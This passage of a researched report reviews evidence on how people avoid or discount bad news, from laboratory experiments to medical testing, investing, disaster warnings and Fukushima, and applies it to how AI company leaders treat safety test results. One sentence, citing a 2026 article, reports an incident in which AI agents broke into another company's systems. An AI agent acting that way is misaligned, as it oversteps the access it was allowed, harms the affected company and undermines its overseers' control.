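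Overall, 29 percent still chose to wait. These avoiders rated the strength of their preference at 6.6 out of 10 on average, and only 6 percent of them said they had none. In an earlier experiment by Falk and Zimmermann, which Sonderegger and colleagues adapted, 52 percent avoided information that could not help them make the outcome less bad. The experiments also differed in other ways, but the comparison fits the idea that people weigh dread against the usefulness of knowing.

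The researchers changed what participants expected of each other by telling them about an earlier group in which either 20 or 80 percent had avoided the information. Participants told 20 percent expected 37 percent of their own group to avoid it, while those told 80 percent expected 59 percent. The latter also expected to feel worse if they learned that the screams were coming, presumably because the screams would be louder, but no different if they learned that there would be silence. Conformity alone doesn't easily explain why only the bad news would become less attractive, so the result supports Bénabou's account, in which other people's denial makes the truth more frightening.

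The evidence for contagion is fairly weak. The difference between 24 and 33 percent barely reached statistical significance, though it grew when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. 42 percent of participants chose to look whatever the others did, and 9 percent always refused.

A group's mix of members could strongly affect how many of them avoid information. Sonderegger and colleagues simulated groups made up mostly of people who look only if enough others do. When 10 percent of members were committed avoiders, 22 percent of the group typically avoided the information, but when 20 percent were committed avoiders, everyone did. Actual groups like those in Nottingham, which had many more committed lookers than committed avoiders, would be harder to push into avoidance. We don't know whether a company's leadership resembles those groups, since people who always want to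 hear bad news might be more likely to leave, or a careful company might choose to hire them.

### Skipping an AI's explanation

*Preference for Explanations* (Chan, 2025), a working paper summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, reports an experiment of this kind involving AI. Participants played loan officers and decided how to allocate a real $10,000 interest-free loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI system had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Participants could choose whether to see its ratings and, in many versions, whether to see an explanation of how it reached them.

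About 80 percent looked at the ratings, but only about 45 percent looked at the explanations when they had the option. Some participants earned a larger bonus if the borrower repaid the loan. They were more eager than the others to see the ratings but more likely to skip the explanations, especially if they knew that the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment. This difference almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, so these participants weren't skipping the explanations simply because they disliked reading them.

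This experiment is closer to the situation of an AI company than most laboratory work is. People wanted the AI's output because it helped them make money, and they were less interested in details that might have made them uncomfortable about using it. But profit explains only part of the avoidance, since more than half of participants skipped the explanations overall and the bonus accounted for a gap of about 10 percentage points.

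A second experiment by Chan suggests another reason. Participants evaluated a loan that the AI had labeled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was behind the label. Then they learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they could disregard the label if the gap was behind it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 26 percent. It rose only when the experimenter took them through the reasoning, and then by 24 percent. These participants had nothing to feel guilty about. They undervalued the explanation because they didn't see how they could use it.

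### Mistakes about extinction without a motive

People can also misjudge catastrophic risks when they have all the relevant figures and no reason to prefer a comforting answer. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 online participants in the United States to divide a hypothetical $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters, any of which would end humanity. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending would reduce it, and their aim was to maximize the chance that none occurred.

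Humanity has to survive all the disasters, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. Suppose there are two disasters, with survival chances of 4 and 40 percent. Raising the first chance by 5 percentage points, to 9 percent, gives an overall chance of 3.6 percent (0.09 × 0.40). Raising the second by 40 points, to 80 percent, gives only 3.2 percent (0.04 × 0.80), so the smaller gain against the deadlier disaster helps more.

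For each disaster, let s be the current chance of survival and a the amount by which the whole budget would raise it. Elga and colleagues proved that the best strategy is to spend first on the disaster with the lowest ratio s/a. Spending raises this ratio, and once it reaches the next-lowest ratio, the money should go to both disasters in amounts that keep their ratios equal.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

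| Disaster | Survival chance now (s) | Gain from the whole budget (a) | s/a | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40 points | 0.5 | $87.5 million |
| B | 50% | 40 points | 1.25 | $12.5 million |
| C | 80% | 10 points | 8 | Nothing |

The best allocation raises the chance of surviving all three disasters from 8 percent to about 24 percent, compared with less than 18 percent for an even split.

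Participants spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. They responded better to how much difference the money would make. Describing the projects in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't improve their choices. Telling them by how much the full budget would multiply each chance of survival didn't help either. In the version with that figure, 59 percent of people failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other versions.

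The budget was hypothetical and participants had no financial stake in any of the disasters, so self-interest can't explain these mistakes. Some participants may not have tried very hard, since little depended on their answers. But the finding is a reason not to treat a poor allocation of money as evidence of denial. A government that spreads its budget evenly over pandemics, nuclear war and AI may be making an arithmetic mistake rather than avoiding the truth. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers complete spending plans, each labeled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so they don't have to do the multiplication themselves.

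### From participants to AI leaders

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers, and the stakes were a few dollars, a short burst of noise or a mild shock. Exley and Kessler's larger payments only went up to $6. It isn't clear how the results would change for someone with billions of dollars at stake. An excuse would be worth much more to her, but so would accurate information. She could also hire people to read everything for her, so inattention should explain less of what she fails to learn. Experiments with officials and managers help show whether expertise matters, but they don't test stakes this large.

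Most participants also made only one or a few decisions, about information they could understand at a glance, whereas executives decide about safety tests repeatedly. In the ten-day study by tho Pesch and colleagues, people became less likely to stay ignorant over time, so experiments with a single choice may exaggerate avoidance. But test results for AI models are much harder to interpret than a partner's payoff on a screen, and ambiguity increased wishful thinking in the experiments with shocks.

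The absence of rivals may matter most. When a participant gives up the $6 option, no competitor takes it, whereas an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a company that doesn't. The race experiment described earlier had competitors but gave people little to dread. An AI executive faces competition, guilt about harming others and fear for her own life at the same time, and these experiments can't show how much each would influence her when they conflict.

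## Field evidence from medical testing and finance

The stakes in medicine and finance are much larger than in a laboratory. Some people can learn from a blood test whether they will die of an inherited disease, and investors can log in to see how much of their savings is gone. Researchers have records of who chose to look, but they usually can't assign people to conditions at random, so it is harder to rule out reasons other than avoidance for not looking.

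### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease causes involuntary movements, impaired thinking and psychiatric problems. It usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and kills about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation, and since 1993 a genetic test has been able to show with certainty whether they have it. There is no cure, but knowing the result would help people decide whether to have children and when to retire.

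Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people at risk of Huntington disease in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the genetic test for it when they enrolled. Over about ten years, 7 percent took the test, and only about 5 percent did so before showing symptoms. Rates are similarly low among at-risk people generally, so the choice of participants probably doesn't explain the result. The laboratory fee was only $200 to $300. Sixty percent said a preference for living with uncertainty was an important reason they hadn't taken the test. Only 20 percent said this about the financial cost and 8 percent about the time it takes.

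Clinicians regularly examined the participants for signs of the disease but didn't tell them the results. The participants separately estimated their chance of carrying the mutation. Among untested people whose signs made the clinician at least 99 percent confident that they had the disease, the average estimate was 52 percent, and 11 percent said there was no chance. Some may not have noticed their symptoms, but the participants still looked far too optimistic after Oster and colleagues allowed for this.

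Untested people also made plans like those of confirmed non-carriers, though someone with a 50 percent risk might be expected to fall between non-carriers and carriers. People who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire in a given year as people who knew they didn't, and they made more major changes to their finances and recreation. Even among untested people whose symptoms implied a risk above 90 percent, only retirement rates were noticeably closer to those of carriers.

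This is a reason to prefer models of chosen optimism to models of dread alone. Kőszegi's frightened but realistic patient would refuse the test and still plan for a 50 percent chance of illness. Oster and colleagues instead adapted Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people who haven't taken the test can believe they are healthy but must then act on that belief. For someone living this way, the test is worth

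p(Ω − δ) − C,

where p is her real chance of carrying the mutation, Ω is what she would lose by planning for health and turning out to be ill, δ is the weight she gives to pleasant anticipation, and C is the cost of the test. If the news is bad, she gains Ω by planning better but loses δ, the comfort of looking forward to a healthy life.

Suppose Ω is 0.9 and δ is 0.8, on a scale where a healthy life with the right plans is worth 1. For a person at 50 percent risk, the test is worth only 0.05 before subtracting the expense and effort of taking it. It would be worth 0.45 if she didn't care about anticipation. A long drive to the clinic might put her off, even though the information is very useful. If δ were larger than Ω, she would refuse the test even if it were free and took no effort.

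With δ at 0.8, the value rises to 0.09 at 90 percent risk, because pretending to be healthy becomes a more serious mistake. In the data, too, people with clearer signs were more likely to take the test, and worsening symptoms often prompted them to do so. This may only seem to conflict with the claim, reported by Golman and colleagues, that people avoid information more when they expect the worst. Many of these people did not expect the worst, since they still put their chances at about even.

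People who have accepted that they are ill are much less reluctant to be tested. In a second dataset, 75 percent of those who noticed symptoms before being tested later took a test to confirm the disease. The test could no longer spoil their hopes, and proof of the disease can help with a disability claim. If needles or fees had been the main obstacle, they should have put these people off too.

A more ordinary explanation for the untested people's plans is that retiring too early may be a worse mistake than retiring too late. Oster and colleagues calculated that, to explain the plans, mistakenly planning for illness would have to be at least nine times as bad as mistakenly planning for health. They asked 300 members of the public which retirement error they would prefer, and the answers split evenly. The survey was crude and most respondents had no experience of the disease, but the results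 don't support such a large difference.

### HIV results in Malawi

*The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (Thornton, 2008) reports a randomized trial in rural Malawi that makes avoidance look much weaker. In 2004, nurses offered people free HIV tests at home, and 91 percent accepted. To learn their results, those tested had to go to a temporary center two to four months later, on average two kilometers away. Each person drew a token from a bag and received either nothing or a voucher for up to $3, which they could redeem only after hearing their result.

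Thirty-four percent of those who drew no voucher came to a center. Receiving any voucher raised attendance by 43 percentage points, and even the smallest, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, had a large effect. People who lived more than 1.5 kilometers from a center were about 4 percentage points less likely to come than those who lived closer.

Thornton concluded that fear and stigma, if they mattered at all, were easy to overcome, so the 34 percent figure alone doesn't show that two-thirds of these villagers were afraid to know. An interviewer overheard one woman who had drawn a zero explain that she didn't go because "there was nothing for me there."

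However, the payments don't prove that people felt no dread. In the Huntington's example, a useful test was worth almost nothing to a frightened person, so a small payment could have changed her mind. A voucher also lets people who are seen at an HIV center say they came for the money. Roughly a fifth of the people with vouchers still stayed away. People with HIV were about 5 percentage points less likely to collect their results than people without it, although some may have been too ill to walk.

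Giving people their results immediately seems to raise take-up even more than paying them does. According to J-PAL's *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi*, rapid testing at home raised it the most. Home testing removes both the journey and the months in which people might lose their nerve, so we can't tell whether inconvenience or fear was the bigger obstacle. An AI company that wanted its leaders to see a test result could present it at a meeting they already attend, without needing to know which obstacle matters more.

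Hearing the result did not change behavior much. Two months later, interviewers offered participants cheap condoms. Sexually active people with HIV who had learned their status were three times as likely to buy some as those who hadn't, but on average they bought only two more. Learning that they were uninfected had no significant effect on people's purchases. Condom sales are an imperfect measure, because some people may have stopped having sex instead, but these results are a reason not to assume that people who receive a warning will do much about it.

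### When bad news is useful

An available treatment should make people more willing to be tested for a disease, as in Kőszegi's model. Treatment lets them act on a bad result and makes that result less frightening.

Testing rates for different diseases roughly fit the idea that people are more willing to learn about a risk if they can act on it. Oster and colleagues cite studies in which about 60 percent of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer took a genetic test, and about 40 percent of those with a family history of colon cancer. For Huntington's, the figure is under 10 percent. Carriers of the cancer genes can have more frequent screening or preventive surgery, but this may not fully explain the gap. Some carriers never develop cancer, so a positive result is also less certain bad news than it is for Huntington's.

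The Malawi trial fits this pattern less well. About a third of participants expected HIV treatment to be available to most people in their area within five years, and they were no more likely than the others to collect their results. Perhaps treatment that might take five years to arrive was too distant to affect their decision, or perhaps people deterred by a two-kilometer walk weren't thinking about treatment at all.

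An AI evaluation could resemble either kind of medical test. An executive has a good reason to want the result if it might reveal a security flaw that engineers know how to fix. But she may feel more like someone at risk of Huntington's if it might reveal that nobody knows how to control the company's next model. Oster and colleagues suggest that people would be more willing to take tests if they saw more clearly what they would do differently afterwards. For the executive, this could mean planning how to respond to a bad result before running the evaluation.

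### Investors who look away

Investors can check their accounts in seconds, so inconvenience is a much weaker explanation for not looking than it was in Malawi. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) proposed that paying attention to news makes its emotional impact stronger. An investor who hears on the radio that the market has fallen already suspects that she has lost money, but she can limit her distress by not looking at her balance. They examined log-in records from the American investment company Vanguard and the Swedish pension authority, and found that investors checked their accounts more often in rising markets.

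*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) used daily records for about 1.2 million Vanguard retirement accounts in 2007 and 2008, and focused on 100,000 whose owners received no paper statements and so had to log in to see their balances. Log-ins were 9.5 percent lower after days when the Dow Jones index fell than after other days. Falls over the previous week and month also reduced log-ins. The effect was stronger among men and wealthier investors, and people who behaved this way in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008.

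Trading explains very little of how often investors look at their accounts. This weakens the objection that investors might log in less in falling markets because they have decided not to trade, rather than because they dread looking. Over the two years, the median investor logged in on 36 days and traded on one. In the simpler comparisons, the number of log-ins fell significantly after a down day, but the number of accounts that traded didn't.

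Weekends provide a better test because markets are closed and prices don't change. More people logged in on both Saturday and Sunday after the market had risen, though they could learn nothing new from the second visit. Unlike other investors, those who held only bonds logged in more when stocks fell. They may have enjoyed being reminded that they had no losses on shares.

*Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) showed that people avoid looking even at losses they already know about. The study used records from the British broker Barclays Stockbroking that included each investor's holdings. People logged in more when a stock they had recently bought was up than when it was down, whatever the wider market had done, including on days when the market was closed. Investors with a loss on one stock also bought and sold fewer other stocks, but this difference vanished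 or nearly vanished once the researchers accounted for log-ins. At least for these investors, not wanting to look seems to have reduced trading, rather than the other way around.

In an experiment, the same researchers emailed investors the recent performance of their largest holding and offered to pay them for answering a survey about it. People whose stock had gained were about 21 percent more likely to respond. In a second experiment, doubling the payment had less effect than whether the stock was up or down. In a third, a promise of new information about the stock made little difference. Investors whose stock had fallen didn't want to think about the news, but they weren't trying to stay ignorant of it, since they had already received it. An AI executive who has read a frightening report may similarly put off the next meeting about it, and sending her the report again won't help.

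The ostrich effect is real but modest, since log-ins dropped by only 9.5 percent. It also seems to reverse when the news is bad enough. People began to log in more after daily falls of more than about 3 percent, which were rare outside the crisis of late 2008. Looking away doesn't always harm long-term savers. Sicherman and colleagues found that the investors most prone to the effect traded less in falling markets, which may have kept some of them from selling in a panic.

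### Bankers and their own houses

The managers who ran mortgage securitization before the 2008 financial crisis are probably the closest parallel to AI insiders in the field evidence, because they were experts who earned a great deal from an activity that turned out to be dangerous. Their banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. When house prices crashed, many of these securities lost much of their value. Many people believe the bankers knew what was coming and kept selling for the bonuses.

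Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied how these managers bought and sold their own homes to find out what they believed. A manager who privately expected a crash might praise mortgage securities at work because her bonus depended on it, but she would have no reason to buy a beach house with her own money. She would be more likely to sell a second home, or at least delay buying one. Private choices can reveal beliefs when people stand to lose by being wrong and have no employer to please.

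The researchers took the names of 400 mid-level securitization managers, such as vice presidents and traders, from the attendance list of an industry conference in early 2006. They traced the managers' home purchases and sales in public records and compared them with those of 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't work in real estate. Adding up the annual rates for 2004 to 2006, the last years of the boom, gives these figures:

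| Group | Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners | Second or more expensive homes bought, per 100 homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Securitization managers | 9 | 29 |
| Stock analysts | 13 | 22 |
| Lawyers | 11 | 20 |

The differences in sales are small enough to be due to chance. The difference in purchases is clearest in 2005, when the managers bought significantly more than the analysts. The managers were especially bold relative to the analysts in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York. Their trades between 2000 and 2010 left them worse off than if they had kept the homes they started with, and their loss was about 2.7 percentage points greater than the analysts' loss. Managers on the selling side of the business, who would probably have known most about the bad loans, did worse than those on the buying side.

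Large bonuses could explain some of these purchases, since a manager might want a bigger house even if she expected its price to fall. The analysts are a useful comparison here because they worked for similar firms and their incomes also rose in the boom. The managers did not buy cheaper homes relative to their incomes, as people might if they thought the bonuses would soon stop. They also did not borrow a larger share of the price, which would have left more of the risk with the lender. They sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom soon afterwards, which suggests they hadn't planned for the crash. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether any of the managers bet against housing in other ways, but such bets were difficult and expensive at the time.

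The most natural reading is that the managers were sincerely wrong about house prices. In *What the Bankers Knew*, from the Tuck School of Business, Cheng suggested asking whether bankers got caught up in the hype, not only whether they deceived people. This reading also fits Bénabou's model of groupthink, in which people in denial act on the same beliefs in private as in public. But the housing records can't show why the managers were wrong. They may have explained away bad news because their jobs depended on it, or reasoned as well as anyone could with the information they had. People who were optimistic about housing may also have been more likely to choose these jobs.

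People in the mortgage securities industry could also have known about smaller problems. Emails from later lawsuits show some of them calling particular securities garbage, but a trader could believe that and still expect house prices to hold up across the country. Similarly, an AI researcher might think her company's last safety test was poor without expecting a catastrophe, so an embarrassing email about the test would not prove that she secretly expected one.

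### How far the comparison with AI goes

Repeating the housing study with AI executives would be useful, but their private choices would reveal much less because nobody can escape the danger. A banker who foresaw the crash could sell her second home and come out ahead. An executive who expects AI to kill everyone gains nothing by selling her shares, because she won't be alive to spend the money. Market prices are hard to interpret for the same reason. An executive who puts the chance at 10 percent should still save for retirement, because she will probably live to retire. The method could work for narrower beliefs, such as how much an executive trusts her company's AI agents, which might show in whether she lets them manage her bank account.

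The executive's private reasons for looking may also be weaker than a patient's. Someone who learns that she has the Huntington's mutation can plan better, and she gets most of the benefit herself. An executive who stops a dangerous project might save her own life along with everyone else's, but she could also lose her company. In the formula above, her own Ω could be small even when the benefit to the world is enormous, while she bears any loss of comfort herself. She could therefore be more tempted than the patient to avoid the information.

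AI safety tests are also much easier to argue with than the Huntington's test, whose result is certain. Someone who wants to keep hoping has to refuse the genetic test, but an executive can commission an evaluation and dispute the result. Oster and colleagues speculate that a less accurate medical test might attract more people because it would leave them some hope. If this is right, motivated discounting should be more common in AI companies than refusal to test, and the number of tests a company runs is a poor measure of how willing its leaders are to hear bad news. The closer medical parallel is with Huntington's symptoms, since people whose symptoms made the disease almost certain still thought they had an even chance of having it.

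Finally, the investors and bankers got feedback. Investors can see a new price every trading day, and after very large falls many of them did look. The securitization managers were wrong for several years, but then house prices fell and many of them lost their jobs. An AI company learns quickly if its model writes bad code, because customers complain, but if its leaders are underestimating the chance of a catastrophe, they can keep doing so through every successful release.

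## Field evidence from disaster warnings

People on hurricane-prone coasts also get misleading feedback, because most of the storms they hear about don't damage their homes. Since the 1950s, sociologists and psychologists have studied how such people respond to warnings, and the idea of normalcy bias comes from this research. Residents who ignore a warning risk their own lives and seldom profit from it, so their mistakes are harder to blame on guilt or greed.

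### Disbelief and checking

The American sociologist Thomas Drabek studied families who evacuated during the 1965 Denver flood. Many didn't believe the first warning and phoned relatives or looked for more news before leaving. His survey of the field, *Human System Responses to Disaster* (1986), describes disbelief as the usual first response. *The Continuity Principle* (Omer and Alon, 1994) defines normalcy bias as underestimating how likely a disaster is or how much it will disrupt. It pairs this with an "abnormalcy bias", underestimating how well people will cope. Officials show abnormalcy bias when they delay a warning for fear of panic, which is rare in disasters.

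In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, Mileti and Sorensen (1990) divided people's response to a warning into steps. People hear the warning, work out what it means, decide whether to believe it and whether it applies to them, and then choose what to do. Along the way they look for confirmation by asking neighbors, checking other news sources or looking outside, which disaster researchers call "milling".

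Checking is often reasonable. Suppose a warning has a probability p of being right, and a precaution costs c. If the danger is real, checking first adds a probability d of being caught by it, at a loss of L. If the check gives the right answer, it is worthwhile when

(1 − p)c > p × d × L.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A family is warned of a hurricane two days away. The warning has a 25 percent chance of being right, evacuating costs $1,000, and being caught in the storm is as bad as losing $1 million. If the warning is right, spending an hour on phone calls to check it adds a 0.1 percent chance of being caught. Checking saves an average of $750 by avoiding needless evacuation and adds an average loss of $250, so the family should make the calls. Now suppose the warning is for a tornado a few minutes away, going to the basement is only as bad as losing $10, and checking adds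 a 10 percent chance of being caught. Checking then saves an average of $7.50 and adds an average loss of $25,000, so the family should go straight to the basement.

Observers who know how a storm turned out can easily call any delay a bias. If the hurricane turns away, a family that waited has saved $1,000, and no one calls its delay a bias. People also evacuate unnecessarily. In preliminary results from a Hurricane Irma survey published by PreventionWeb, almost half of those who evacuated lived outside the areas under mandatory orders. *Collecting longitudinal, perishable social science observations during hurricanes*, which surveyed the same people repeatedly during hurricanes between 2020 and 2022, found that they updated their perceptions as the storms developed. The term "normalcy bias" is more useful when limited to people who still expect an ordinary day after the threat has been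 reliably confirmed, or who keep checking when delay is dangerous and the precaution takes little money or effort.

### Interviews as hurricanes approached

Most evacuation surveys take place afterwards, when people may misremember how worried they were. Robert Meyer and colleagues instead had interviewers phone coastal residents two to three days before a storm's expected closest approach. *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability* (2018) combines their surveys for Hurricanes Isaac (355 people) and Sandy (538) with earlier ones for Earl (633) and Irene (805). Only 7 to 10 percent of calls led to a completed interview, so the samples may not be representative.

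Before officials ordered evacuations for Hurricane Sandy, almost 60 percent of residents in threatened areas said they would leave if told to. Once the orders came, fewer than 40 percent said so, and the figure kept falling. Interviewers saw no noticeable drop in the number of people at home after the orders, which suggests that few had left and that the decline wasn't due to willing residents being gone when the interviewers called. According to the researchers, leaving sounds sensible in the abstract, but an actual order makes people think about traffic and where to sleep. An AI company's promise to pause if a future model proves dangerous could weaken in the same way as the pause gets closer.

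Before Isaac and Sandy, residents overestimated their chance of hurricane-force winds about fivefold on average. Yet only 13 percent of those threatened by Isaac and 17 percent of those threatened by Sandy expected to be harmed personally. Flooding was the main danger in all four storms, but 79 percent of people interviewed before Earl were most concerned about wind. Before Isaac, 40 percent of those living within 500 feet of water thought wind was their primary risk. People have felt strong wind and can imagine more of it, but few have seen seawater flood their home. Similarly, someone who is sincerely worried that AI will cause more fraud and bad publicity may still be unprepared for anything worse.

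Delay was common too. More than half of the people who didn't have storm shutters up before Irene and Isaac said it was too soon. In the Sandy survey, 164 people said the hurricane had arrived or was less than six hours away. Only three of them had put up window protection for it, and another 18 had permanent protection. Many of the others probably owned no shutters, so any mistake they made dated from years before.

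These surveys give less support than Drabek's work to the idea that people check with each other. Between 3 and 13 percent of respondents named friends or neighbors as a recent source of information, while almost 90 percent named television. But people may not notice how much their neighbors influence them. Among those planning to leave before Sandy, 23 percent gave friends or relatives as the main reason, compared with 1 percent of those planning to stay.

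### False alarms

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings. To test this, Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that prove false) between 1986 and 2004. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries, other things being equal.

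That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone took shelter. Places with many false alarms might also differ in ways their statistics missed. Surveys of residents have had mixed results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning. A county's false-alarm ratio predicted whether residents had taken protective action, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. It isn't obvious how a rate that people misjudge could change their behavior. They may respond to it without noticing, or the rate may reflect some other difference between counties.

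*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to take shelter, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of warnings that were false alarms didn't predict who would take shelter, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to do so. Dow and Cutter found a similar result for hurricanes. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened soon afterwards, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions.

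Some warnings about AI have also been false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence that misuse had occurred. Critics still bring this up. The tornado research is a reason to take the harm from false alarms seriously, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet, because many people still respond to warnings after one fails. Mileti and Sorensen advised officials to explain why a predicted disaster didn't happen. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public that a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why.

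### When a near miss reassures people

A false alarm may leave people wondering whether there was ever any danger. In a near miss the danger was real, yet Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin have found that near misses often make people less careful.

In experiments published in 2011 and summarized by Newswise, participants decided how much flood insurance to buy or whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Those with a history of escaping damage by chance chose less insurance than the others, in some cases none, and were less willing to evacuate, although the information they had suggested a high risk. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same mistake as the general public.

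Some reassurance after a lucky escape can be rational. If a newcomer to the coast thinks a hurricane is equally likely to have a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of wrecking her house, her overall estimate is 30 percent. After a storm leaves the house undamaged, the lower figure becomes more likely, and her estimate should fall to about 24 percent. But she learns much less if she already knows the risk, or knows that she was saved only because the storm turned at the last minute. The participants in these experiments had information about the risk, so the researchers regard their extra confidence as an error.

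By the same arithmetic, an uneventful record is only weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose each new AI model has either a 1 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of causing one, and the two are equally likely. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, the probability that the risk is 1 percent falls only from 50 to about 45 percent. Even that small drop overstates the reassurance, because the calculation assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

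Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that whether a near miss reassures people depends on whether they see it as a disaster that didn't occur or as one that almost happened. If a hurricane leaves her house untouched, a resident may conclude that the house is sturdy. If the storm drops a tree on the car she has just left, she is more likely to think about what could have happened. They found this pattern in choices about evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the two kinds "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. She believes they mainly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, rather than how likely they think it is. If so, giving people the correct probability would do little to correct their error.

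Optimism seems to be part of the process. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about an earlier, harmless near miss. Those participants were more optimistic in general and took fewer precautions, but were no more willing to take risks for their own sake. This looks more like normalcy bias than motivated discounting, since nobody gave them a reason to want the reassurance.

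These were hypothetical choices, and evidence from real storms is harder to interpret. In 2019 Hurricane Dorian headed for Florida as a Category 5 storm but never made landfall there. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 871 residents during the threat and questioned 255 of them again months later, when they were less worried about flooding. This fits the near-miss experiments, but worry could have fallen even if the near miss had not led anyone to underestimate the risk. People naturally worry less once a hurricane has gone, and the researchers had no measure of how worried these residents had been before it formed.

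In the Oman Observer article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency argued that recent AI incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, are easy to dismiss because they did no serious harm. The experiments partly support this. A company can describe such an incident as proof that its safeguards work, or explain what the system could have done with more time or worse luck. Both accounts may be accurate, but people who hear the second are more likely to take precautions.

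### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had about three years to act on an estimate that a tsunami could flood its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, much longer than the few days households usually have to act on a hurricane warning.

In 2002 a Japanese government earthquake research body judged that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In 2008 TEPCO commissioned a calculation based on this judgment. It showed a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters at the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. TEPCO had designed for 5.7 meters, and four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground about 10 meters above sea level.

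Engineers took the 15.7-meter figure to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, that June. Building a seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years. In July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assumptions behind the estimate, and TEPCO built no new defenses while it waited. TEPCO gave the figure to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site to a height of up to about 15 meters and knocked out nearly all its power, and three reactors melted down.

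In 2012, an independent inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". It found that TEPCO, the plant's operator, and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity there. According to the inquiry, TEPCO interpreted the evidence to suit itself and delayed action by presenting alternative studies and lobbying, and the regulators were too close to the company to insist that it act.

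Judges have been less certain that anyone should have foreseen the disaster. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence, finding that they could not have predicted so large a tsunami with enough confidence to justify shutting the plant down. The Tokyo High Court agreed in 2023, and the Supreme Court made the surviving defendants' acquittals final in 2025. But in a shareholders' suit in 2022, the Tokyo District Court found the 2002 assessment credible enough to require action and ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. The High Court overturned that order in 2025. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable, reasoning that defenses designed for the predicted tsunami would probably have failed against the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction.

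Two civil courts disagreed about the same shareholders' suit because they differed over how confident an executive must be in a warning before she has to act on it. Criminal courts demand stronger proof than civil ones, but that doesn't explain this disagreement, since both courts were civil.

TEPCO doesn't fit the definition of information avoidance, because it paid for the estimate and its managers saw the result. Motivated discounting is plausible, since accepting the figure would have been very expensive. But seismologists and engineers disagreed about the 2002 assessment, and everyone who has judged the managers has done so knowing what happened.

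Asking experts to review a surprising estimate is sensible, and it might have justified delaying a costly seawall. It is a much weaker excuse for leaving doors and backup power equipment unprotected during a review that lasted years. The court that ruled for the shareholders similarly found that waterproofing important buildings could have prevented the accident. For an AI company with an alarming but disputed test result, the equivalent would be to tighten security and restrict the model while outside experts examine the test.

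TEPCO was a regional utility with little competition, so pressure to outpace rivals can't explain its delay. The expense of the remedy and the uncertainty of the science were apparently enough to cause it. An agreement that ended the race between AI companies would remove one reason to put off safety measures, but executives could still put them off because of expense or scientific uncertainty.

### Why officials may prefer relief to prevention

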